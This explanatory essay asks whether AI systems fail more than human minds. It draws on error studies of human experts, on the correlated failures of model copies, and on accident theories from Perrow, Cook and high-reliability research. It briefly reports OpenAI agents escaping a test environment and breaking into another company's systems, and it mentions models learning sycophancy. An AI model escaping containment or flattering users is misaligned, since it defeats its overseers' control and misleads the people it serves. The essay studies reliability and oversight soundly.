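# Whether AI systems are more broken than human minds, and what arguments from complex-system failure say about AI reliability

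## What it means for a mind to be broken, and how reliable people are

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that AI systems are more broken than human minds, meaning that they fail more often or in stranger ways because of how developers make them. Engineers design a bridge or a payroll program part by part and can say what each part is for. Developers instead produce a large neural network by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well, and they cannot say in detail what the numbers do. These writers conclude that such a system probably contains many undiscovered faults. Critics reply that human minds arose in a similar way, that people make many mistakes, and that engineers can test and repair an AI system in ways that are impossible with a person. The dispute bears on practical decisions, such as whether a hospital should let a program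 read biopsies unsupervised.

People may expect an AI system to be dependable because it is a machine, like a pocket calculator, or erratic because it is a mind that somebody grew and has hardly tested. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI systems are unlike conventional software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody can say precisely why a generative model summarising a financial document produces one word and not another, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he compared them to a child's developing brain and said that making them reliable is very difficult.

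The comparison with a brain can be used to argue for or against AI reliability, since the surgeons and airline pilots people rely on also have grown brains. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, called people "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". However, the scientists he surveyed judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Researchers at Anthropic have since taken up his suggestion that an AI might fail the way people often do, through behaviour that serves no consistent objective.

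### Five meanings of "broken"

"Broken" can mean at least five things in this argument, and a system may do badly on one and well on another. All of them concern unintended failure, which here means behaviour that neither the builder nor the user wanted, whatever its cause.

- Error rate: the share of attempts that go wrong.
- Run-to-run variation: how much the result differs when the same system repeats the same task.
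- Foreseeability: whether anyone could have said in advance which cases the system would get wrong.
- Severity: how much damage a failure does.
- Shared failure: a fault that all copies of a system have, so that they fail on the same case together.

Error rate and run-to-run variation are easy to confuse. Jason Collins, who blogs about decision-making, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that shows a different weight each time is noisy, while one that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, so it is wrong every time without varying at all. A critical forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, applies the point to AI with the example of a model so broken that it gives the same answer to every input, which makes it perfectly consistent.

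In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that language models' mistakes are much harder to foresee than people's. He says the models' errors do not cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. He also says a model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Such a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right, so users get no warning of its errors. Whether models' errors are spread so evenly across topics needs to be measured. United Nations University's *Strange Errors and Familiar Flaws* adds that people who make incomprehensible mistakes are rare and seldom get important decisions to make. If so, error rates for working professionals already exclude some of the least predictable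 people.

Severity matters most for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools instead of giving one answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of their failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity can therefore be misleading. If 999 failures cost $10 each and the thousandth costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010, which is far from the cost of any actual failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) derives four dimensions of agent reliability, with metrics, from safety-critical engineering.

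### How developers make a language model

Run-to-run variation and shared failure both follow fairly directly from how developers build and run a language model. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Developers start with random parameters and a huge collection of text. The training program feeds the network a passage, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and calculates which small change to each parameter would have made that word more probable. It makes those changes and repeats the process an enormous number of times, moving to the next passage each time.

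The resulting network can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Both stages are optimised processes, meaning that they keep whatever scores better on some measure. Evolution is another, and some writers argue that it tested human brains far more thoroughly than training tests a network. In training, what scores well may not be what the developer wanted. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of sycophancy, which models probably developed partly because training often rewarded them for flattering users.

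The finished network is also a complex system, which means that its many parts interact and nobody can work out its overall behaviour by studying those parts one at a time. One reason, according to Deloitte's *AI interpretability challenge*, is that the same parameters often encode several unrelated features, so a small change in input can have unpredictable effects. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

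After training, the developer can copy the parameters exactly, so every copy of the model starts with the same faults. When the model writes, the program picks each word at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, about one run in ten will produce "Lyon". Each chosen word affects the probabilities of all the words after it, so two runs that differ early can end up very different. Developers can reduce the randomness until the program always picks the most probable word. This removes most of the variation between runs, but doesn't fix the cases where the most probable word is wrong.

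### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 clerks judge the same case, and each clerk gets 5% of cases wrong, independently of the others. About 50 will be wrong on any given case. The number follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so it will nearly always fall between 30 and 70.

If 1,000 copies of one model replace the clerks, and the copies all make the same errors, then all 1,000 are wrong on 5% of cases and none are wrong on the other 95%. The mean number of wrong copies per case is still 50, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 218.

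Random sampling puts real copies somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance that a single run gets a particular case wrong. If *p* is 5% on every case, identical copies behave exactly like the independent clerks. If *p* is 100% on one case in twenty and zero on the rest, they all fail together. For *N* copies with independent random draws, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

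*N* × (average of *p*(1 − *p*) over cases) + *N*² × (variance of *p* across cases).

The term with *N* comes from chance, and the term with *N*² comes from some cases being harder for the model than others. With many copies in use, the second term is much larger than the first. A model that is always right on 90% of cases and right half the time on the other 10% again has an error rate of 5%, and the standard deviation for 1,000 copies is about 150.

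| Who judges the case | Error rate | Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Standard deviation | Error rate when three vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clerks | 5% | About 50 on every case | About 7 | 0.7% |
| Copies that share all errors | 5% | 0 on 95% of cases, 1,000 on 5% | About 218 | 5% |
| Copies that toss a coin on hard cases | 5% | 0 on 90% of cases, about 500 on 10% | About 150 | 5% |

The difference matters when an organisation asks for more opinions. If three independent clerks vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same case, which happens 0.7% of the time. Three copies that share their errors are no more reliable than one. Voting also doesn't help on the coin-toss cases, because the majority of three coin tosses is still equally likely to be right or wrong. An advantage of shared faults is that a single repair can remove them from every copy.

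### How reliable people are

Real clerks are not independent either, and they often disagree far more than their employers expect. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls an exercise at a large insurance company. He had many underwriters, who price policies, put a dollar value on the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters picked at random to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports, and among the adjusters who decide payouts on claims it was 43%. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by 55% of their average, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* illustrates.

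Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such an exercise a noise audit. Firms can overlook noise for a long time. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial company whose longtime customer accidentally sent the same file to two offices, received two very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

This kind of audit can't give an error rate, because nobody knows the correct price of a policy. It also compares different people, whereas run-to-run variation in a model corresponds to one person judging the same case twice. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) measured that kind of variation in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. They gave 118 pathologists the same skin biopsies on two occasions at least eight months apart, without telling them that the slides were the same, and sorted the diagnoses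 into five classes from harmless mole to thicker invasive melanoma. The pathologists put a slide in the same class both times in 66.9% of readings. They were more consistent for the most harmless class (76.7%) and the most dangerous (82.6%) than for moderately abnormal moles (35.2%). The classes lead to different treatments, from nothing further to cutting away at least a centimetre of surrounding skin.

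Pathologists do better than this in ordinary practice, where hard cases are less common than in the set Elmore and her colleagues used. Class I, the most harmless, made up about 10% of their slides but 83% of the biopsies in a large health plan. After adjusting for this difference, they estimated that a panel of experienced pathologists would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in the United States, and would find 8.0% too severe and 9.2% too mild. Of the 187 pathologists in the first round, 86% said they were at least moderately confident in such assessments.

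The experts whose diagnoses serve as the standard also disagree with each other. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience review 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. The treating dermatologists had some sense of when their own diagnoses were doubtful. The panel rejected their diagnosis in 10 of the 14 cases where they had rated their confidence lowest, compared with 18% of the cases where they had rated it highest.

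How often experts agree with themselves varies widely by task, so there is no single human figure to compare a model against. The four radiologists in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* read 65 lung scans twice and changed between 11 and 21 of their readings. In *Inter-rater and Intra-rater Reliability in the Radiographic Diagnosis of Growth Arrest*, a small study of children's fractures, surgeons re-read 39 cases, and their average self-agreement was −0.05 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The six readers in *Agreement on MRI Diagnosis in Compressive Malignant Vertebral Fractures* scored between 0.80 and 1.0.

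Fingerprint comparison allows a cleaner measurement, because researchers can know which prints came from the same finger. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes tests in which examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers in 0.1% of comparisons and wrongly declared prints from the same finger to be different in 7.5%. When 72 of the examiners saw some of the same pairs again seven months later, they repeated about 90% of their matches and exclusions and changed most of the rest to "inconclusive". They repeated none of the four false matches but 30% of the false exclusions.

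Those results also bear on whether people make the same mistakes. No two examiners made the same false match, which would be expected if they erred independently and the error was that rare. But 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, and they frequently made them on the same pairs. The pairs were deliberately challenging, and the examiners worked without the second check that a laboratory may add, so the rates do not apply directly to casework.

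For routine actions, as opposed to expert judgement, risk analysts in the nuclear industry use standard error probabilities. HEART, which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from 0.0004, or one error in 2,500, for a completely familiar and highly practised task. For an unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, the starting figure is 0.55. The analyst then multiplies the figure to allow for conditions such as time pressure. These are planning values, not counts from a particular control room. By these figures, the same person can be more than a thousand times as error-prone in one situation as in another.

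Minds also go wrong over months and years. Ronald Kessler and colleagues surveyed American households and estimated in 2005 that 46.4% of adults had met the criteria for at least one mental disorder at some point in their lives. That figure makes it hard to treat a mind that never has a disorder as the norm. It doesn't measure how reliable people are at their jobs, because many of these disorders are mild or temporary, and a person with one may do excellent work.

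### Why the ideal person is the wrong comparison

People who find a model's mistakes absurd often compare it with a person who is rested, attentive, well informed and aware of the limits of his knowledge. Comparison with an ideal also distorts judgements of the human mind. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* reviews a 2008 book in which the psychologist Gary Marcus describes the mind as a kluge, a clumsy but workable solution. Marcus compares human memory with a computer's, which finds each item by its address. According to the review, this ignores how much storage and search time perfect memory would require, and how it might affect learning. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained neural networks on grammatical relationships and found that a network with extensive memory missed the core concepts. A network that at first forgot everything after a few words learned basic rules, and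 as its memory grew it learned more than the unrestricted one.

The review traces Marcus's criticism of language models to the same standard. Hallucinations, or confident false statements, look like plain failure to someone who believes a perfect alternative is available. The review recommends judging apparent defects in both evolved and artificial minds against realistic alternatives.

For a hospital, the realistic alternative to a model that reads biopsies is the pathologist it employs now, with the same mix of cases and whatever second reading the hospital can afford. Elmore and her colleagues estimate that an expert panel would overturn about 17% of the diagnoses American patients receive, so a model that got 15% wrong could be an improvement, even though it would look broken beside a doctor who never errs. Still, a lower error rate would not settle which to use. If every hospital in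 a region relied on the same model, they would all miss any type of melanoma that it missed, and a second opinion from another hospital there would no longer help.

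## What the study of industrial accidents predicts about AI

Sociologists and engineers have spent decades studying why hazardous technologies such as nuclear power stations fail, and several researchers have applied their conclusions to AI. The accident researchers study whole systems, including the people who run the machines, because a system can be dangerous even when each part is good. The best-known theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident, however well people manage them.

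### Perrow's two axes

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly the parts depend on each other. In a system with linear interactions, such as an assembly line, each part affects the next in a planned order, and operators can see where a fault is. In a system with complex interactions, parts also affect each other in ways nobody planned. According to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US government's health-care research agency, Perrow meant systems in which no single operator can immediately foresee an action's consequences.

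Coupling is about time and slack. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches others too fast for anyone to step in. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give a university as an example of loose coupling, because it can find a substitute for a professor who is unable to teach. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list examples of every combination:

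| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Small failures happen all the time in any system. Perrow predicted that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, several of these failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the trouble will spread before the operators can work out what is happening. He called this a normal accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, another summary of the book, points out that "normal" means inherent in the system, not frequent.

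He developed the theory from the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which he also analysed in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981). The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves closed, so no water got through. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let out pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The operators believed it was shut while cooling water poured out, because the light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Other instruments suggested the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and much of the core melted.

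None of these faults alone would have destroyed the reactor. As Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, which did not include this combination.

Each safety device added to prevent accidents can also interact with everything already in the system. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of parts, and one more part adds another 100. Most of these pairs will never matter, but a few may. Tests of a new safety system helped produce the 1986 Chernobyl meltdown, according to Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents*. Workers may also take less care because they count on a backup, and managers may use the extra safety margin to run the plant faster.

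### Systems that are always partly broken

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook goes further than Perrow and claims that complex systems always "run as broken systems". A hospital or a power grid contains many flaws at any moment, and these change as staff, equipment and procedures change. The system still works, partly because it has backups and partly because the people in it constantly adjust. For example, they move resources to where they expect high demand, or prepare a way to retreat if something goes wrong. An accident happens when several flaws combine and nobody intervenes, so Cook thinks looking for a single root cause is a mistake.

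If Cook is right, having known faults does not distinguish an AI system from a well-run hospital. The number of those faults that somebody catches before they do harm is more informative.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design and in how the parts interact (quoted in the trade magazine Control). *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two groups.) American health-care providers used a model to decide which patients needed extra care, and its developers had it predict each patient's health-care costs as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model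 underestimated their needs. Checking how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

### From power stations to neural networks

A large neural network is a complex system, so some AI safety researchers expect general findings about complex systems to apply to it. They expect developers to discover many of its failures through experience, not by inspecting its structure, and they expect a larger version of a network to behave differently from a smaller one. They also say that catastrophes can be avoided even though failures are inevitable. These findings cannot show that AI is more broken than human minds, because the human brain is a complex system too. Complex systems can still be analyzed; epidemiologists, for example, can make useful statistical predictions about epidemics.

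Perrow's axes apply less clearly to a network, because he was writing about parts that an operator can tell apart. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and programmers checked the output of each step before passing it on. A modern system does the whole job with one network. It has fewer parts in Perrow's sense, but Bianchi and colleagues regard it as more complex, because a check can no longer stop an error partway through. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that treating a large model as a single component only moves the interactions inside it.

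Bianchi and his colleagues think Perrow's axes leave out AI's easy availability and incomplete design, both of which matter. Few organisations can build a nuclear reactor, but almost anyone can download a model and connect it to something, so a small risk recurs in many places. Suppose that 10,000 companies each run an AI system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

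They call a design incomplete when developers release a model once it reaches a certain score, knowing that it will get some cases wrong. They argue that people might accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time, depending on what happened the rest of the time. They also point out that a model with the same error rate as a person makes more errors per hour if it works faster.

However, the companies in the example may not fail independently. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that many products rely on the same foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. A defect in one of these models can reach every product built on it. If the average risk per company stayed the same, shared failures would make accidents rarer but much larger, as when the thousand copies of a model are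 all wrong about the same case.

Kolt and his colleagues also describe how a failure can spread between different kinds of system. A power cut can shut down internet connections that the power grid needs, which causes further power cuts. An AI system can start similar loops. If sellers set house prices using a prediction program, its predictions affect the prices it later learns from. Kolt and his colleagues treat the number and strength of an AI system's connections to other systems as a central factor in its risk, and expect systems in closed environments to be less dangerous.

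By the time regulators understand how a failure spreads, it may be too late to stop it. Kolt and his colleagues compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when governments know least. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the most serious failures of complex systems may not be foreseeable.

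Williams and Yampolskiy are more concerned with whether a person could step in. This depends on how long an AI's output takes to have an effect, how well people can see what the system is doing, how often they look, and whether they can correct a fault once they find it. Automated share trading can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone notices a problem. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend keeping a non-AI backup for any AI system that people cannot easily correct or take offline.

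They tried their method on a robot vacuum cleaner and estimated that the robot could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

### The organisations around the machine

High-reliability organisations run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied several, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes their habits. These organisations study near misses as well as accidents, and take a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They bring in people with different expertise to challenge any single explanation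 of an odd event. A small group always keeps track of the true state of operations, teams practise improvising, and anyone may stop the work.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, concludes that people and AI in high-risk work must together form such an organisation, and that nobody should use AI where this is impossible. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales tried at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable at a concert, where officers could check every alarm before acting. If a body camera raised the alarm about a person who may be armed, the officer facing that person would have no chance to check. How dangerous the software is may therefore depend on the organisation using it, even if the error rate stays the same.

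Good habits can also decay. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because each shuttle had returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this gradual change in standards "the normalisation of deviance". The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them.

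Barkett and colleagues argue that leading AI companies are subject to the same process. They identify four causes:

- pressure to release products quickly
- a belief that past success proves safety
- divisions within the company that keep warnings from the people who decide
- weak independent oversight

On the last point, they compare AI companies that test their models under their own rules to Boeing, whose employees did much of the official safety analysis for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

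Barkett and his colleagues admit that their evidence is limited. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often companies with the same habits avoid one. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, the researchers suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' releases. As far as they know, nobody has done this systematically yet.

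### Three deployments on Perrow's axes

A chatbot that answers employees' questions has complex interactions, because nobody can predict in detail what the network will write. But it is loosely coupled, because its answers change nothing until somebody acts on them, and that person can check them first. This puts the chatbot near universities in Perrow's scheme. The coupling becomes much tighter if employees stop checking the answers or can't judge them.

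An agent with write access to a company's systems can change records, send payments and delete files. Suppose it misreads a supplier's new bank details and records the wrong account. The payment program uses that account the same night, and by the time an employee notices, the money has gone to a stranger. How tightly the agent is coupled to the rest of the company depends on the company's choices. A confirmation screen, which Bianchi and colleagues recommend for a car that a language model helps to drive, would loosen the coupling, and so would a one-day delay on payments to new accounts.

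When many agents work together, each agent's output becomes input for others, and they can exchange messages faster than people can read them. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of agents, since ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If all the agents run on the same model, an agent assigned to check the others may also miss their errors. Such a group belongs in the same category as the nuclear plant. Bianchi and his colleagues predicted that AI would move in this direction, although few systems connected models together at the time. By July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

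The last column below applies a scale that Williams and Yampolskiy adapted from earlier work on industrial safety.

| Deployment | Interactions | Coupling | Risk of a system accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot whose answers a person checks | Complex | Loose | Medium |
| Agent with write access, with a person approving each change | Complex | Medium | High |
| Agent with write access and no approval step | Complex | Tight | Catastrophic |
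| Many agents acting on each other's output | Complex | Tight | Catastrophic |

These ratings don't include how much damage the system could do, which Williams and Yampolskiy estimate separately. A hundred agents sorting holiday photographs would get the highest rating even though they could do little harm.

### Whether AI makes a system worse than people do

Perrow's theory does not imply that an AI component is worse than a human one. His main example was a plant that people operated. If people could work as fast as the agents in the table's last row, with the same access and the same links to each other, its prediction would be the same for them.

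AI may still make a system worse indirectly, by replacing people who catch errors. Suppose a doctor makes a serious error in 1% of prescriptions and a pharmacist catches 80% of these errors, so 0.2% of prescriptions reach patients with a serious error. The hospital then replaces the doctor with a program that makes such errors in only 0.5% of prescriptions and, because the program is so accurate, drops the pharmacist's check. Now 0.5% of prescriptions reach patients with a serious error, two and a half times the previous rate, even though the program makes half as many errors as the doctor did.

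Keeping the pharmacist solves the problem only if she stays alert. She has to catch at least 60% of the program's errors for patients to be as safe as before, and these may not be the kinds of errors she learned to look for. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that people who supervise automated systems tend to pay less attention over time, understand the system less well, and lose practice at doing the job themselves. Kroll and colleagues consider human backups generally ineffective for this reason. They add that companies often blame the backup when something goes wrong, making that person what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

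Replacing people can also tighten coupling. A doctor who is wrong about a drug and writes prescriptions by hand can harm only so many patients in a day. A program with the same error could apply it to every patient in a hospital chain within minutes.

AI can also make a system safer, depending on how an organisation uses it. If the hospital kept both the doctor and the pharmacist and added a program that caught half of the remaining errors, the share reaching patients would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Dietterich suggests AI could watch a team for signs of complacency and halt operations. An extra check would still have the drawbacks of any safety device, such as the pharmacist taking less care because she expects the program to catch what she misses.

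### Objections to Perrow, and his side of the argument

Normal accident theory gives no probabilities, and "inevitable" means little without them. A plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has about a 33% chance of one during a 40-year life. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance over 40 years is about 0.4%. Either plant would eventually have an accident if it ran forever, but the second is very unlikely to have one during its working life. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the safety researchers Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed.

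Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. If a complex and tightly coupled system runs safely for 30 years, a supporter can reply that its accident has not happened yet. Deciding which systems are complex also takes judgement, since a process that baffles a novice may look linear to an experienced operator. The theory is easier to test by comparing systems that do similar work. Researchers could compare the number of serious accidents per task between agents that need approval for each change and agents whose changes take effect immediately.

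High-reliability organisations are the main evidence that accidents in complex systems are not inevitable. Roberts proposed reserving the label for organisations that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Large internet companies are an example closer to AI. Their services are complex and constantly changing, but site reliability engineering keeps many of them highly dependable. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When a service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Kroll and colleagues use this example to argue that AI is not fundamentally different from other engineered systems. They note, however, that an error budget works only while managers honour it, and that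 it accepts some failures, whereas safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether.

Kroll and his colleagues also argue that people usually knew about the hazard before a disaster and did not act, as with *Challenger*'s seals. They reject the idea that disasters come mainly from interactions nobody could have foreseen. If they are right, people could prevent many accidents without simplifying the technology.

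Perrow's main reply is that such work needs both local decisions and central control, and that no organisation can fully provide both. When interactions are complex, operators on the spot must decide for themselves, because no rulebook covers every surprise. Tight coupling requires central control, because a local decision immediately affects everything else. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations answer that these organisations do both by centralising goals and training while leaving decisions to the operators.

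He also accepted that people can make a system less complex or less tightly coupled, and he thought better organisation and new technology had done this for air traffic control. If so, air traffic control no longer has the features he considered dangerous, and its good safety record does not count against his argument.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools by taking time into account. An organisation may begin with excellent procedures, but its staff gradually replace them with more convenient ones of their own. This causes no trouble until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together, and then the kind of accident Perrow describes can happen. But this reconciliation leaves the high-reliability school open to the charge it makes against Perrow, because whenever one of its model organisations has a disaster, a supporter can say that it had already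 stopped being a high-reliability organisation.

Leveson rejects both normal accident theory and high-reliability research. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises them for narrow definitions, ambiguous key concepts and confusing reliability with safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

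The difference between reliability and safety matters a great deal for agents. An agent that carries out every instruction exactly is reliable, but it will also delete the customer database if an employee tells it to by mistake. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, so designers begin with the losses they want to prevent and build in limits that keep the system from causing them. The company could, for example, give the agent no permission to delete the database, which would prevent this accident however often the agent or the employee made a mistake.

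## What optimisation and evolution predict about AI

Perrow's theory is about the plant or organisation around a machine, while other arguments about AI reliability start from how developers produce the AI. Several researchers have tried to work out what faults optimisation leaves behind, and their conclusions may apply to evolved brains as well as to trained networks.

### Tuned for some hazards, fragile to others

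In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that a system optimised for high performance in an uncertain environment withstands the disturbances its designers planned for, but becomes extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. They call this condition highly optimised tolerance.

Carlson and Doyle's example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. Sparks are more common in some parts of the forest than in others. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If trees are placed at random, planting more raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond that point, most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. Carlson and Doyle instead had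 a program plant trees one at a time, always on the square that most increased the expected yield. The program left lines of empty squares as firebreaks, and the yield rose above 90%. In designs like this, the firebreaks are closer together where sparks are more common.

The tuned forest has weaknesses that a random one lacks. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through the gap into the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest makes almost no difference. The tuned forest also depends on sparks landing where they used to. If they start landing evenly across the grid, many hit the large patches where fires used to be rare, and large fires become more common than small ones.

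Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, also analyse a simpler version without a map. A designer divides a fixed amount of a resource, such as money or firebreaks, among several hazards. The more the designer allocates to a hazard, the less damage it does.

Suppose there are two hazards with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the total resource is 1, and the loss from a hazard is 1 divided by the resource spent on it. (Manning and her colleagues subtract 1 from each loss, which lowers every figure below by 1 and leaves the best split unchanged.) If the designer spends *r* on the common hazard, the expected loss is

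0.99/*r* + 0.01/(1 − *r*).

The expected loss is lowest when each hazard gets a share of the resource proportional to the square root of its probability. The square roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the common hazard gets 0.909 of the resource and the rare one gets 0.091. The expected loss is then 1.20, compared with 2.00 for an even split.

If conditions change and the two hazards become equally likely, the tuned design's expected loss rises to 6.03. It still loses 1.10 when the formerly common hazard strikes, but it loses 10.95 when the formerly rare one does. The even split's expected loss stays at 2.00. The even split is the better design whenever the probability of the formerly rare hazard exceeds about 9%.

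Something similar could happen in a neural network. Training reduces the average error over the examples, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of them has little influence on the result. If that input later becomes common, the model may do badly on it. Some people also search for or build adversarial inputs, which are inputs meant to make a system fail. In the example, an attacker who could choose the hazard would always choose the neglected one, and the tuned design would lose 10.95 every time.

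The forest is only an analogy, and a network need not divide its capacity by the square-root rule. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a more general trade-off. Large networks cannot maximise both their tolerance of changes in connection strength and their ability to respond to signals and transmit them efficiently. This result covers networks with linear dynamics, in which doubling a signal doubles its effects. The neural networks in AI are not linear, so it doesn't carry over to them directly.

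Developers can also prepare a system for more hazards by adding examples of the neglected input to the training data, or by enlarging the network and the data together. In the two-hazard case, doubling the total resource halves every loss. Designers can also accept slightly worse average performance in return for fewer disasters. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) had the forest's designer treat one large fire as worse than several small ones that burn the same number of trees. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a more cautious designer, but fires that burned the whole forest no longer happened. Newman and colleagues expected such a forest to be less vulnerable to broken firebreaks and changed spark patterns too, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

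The two-hazard case involves the same kind of trade-off. Moving some of the resource to the rare hazard raises the expected loss by about 7% but cuts the worst loss by more than half.

| Resource for common and rare hazard | Expected loss as planned | Loss when the rare hazard strikes | Expected loss if both become equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 and 0.091 (tuned) | 1.20 | 10.95 | 6.03 |
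| 0.80 and 0.20 (cautious) | 1.29 | 5.00 | 3.13 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 (even) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Newman and his colleagues add in a note that the penalty for caution could be larger in other models. Caution also does little about a hazard that nobody has thought of. Such a hazard gets no resources, so its loss has no upper limit in this formula.

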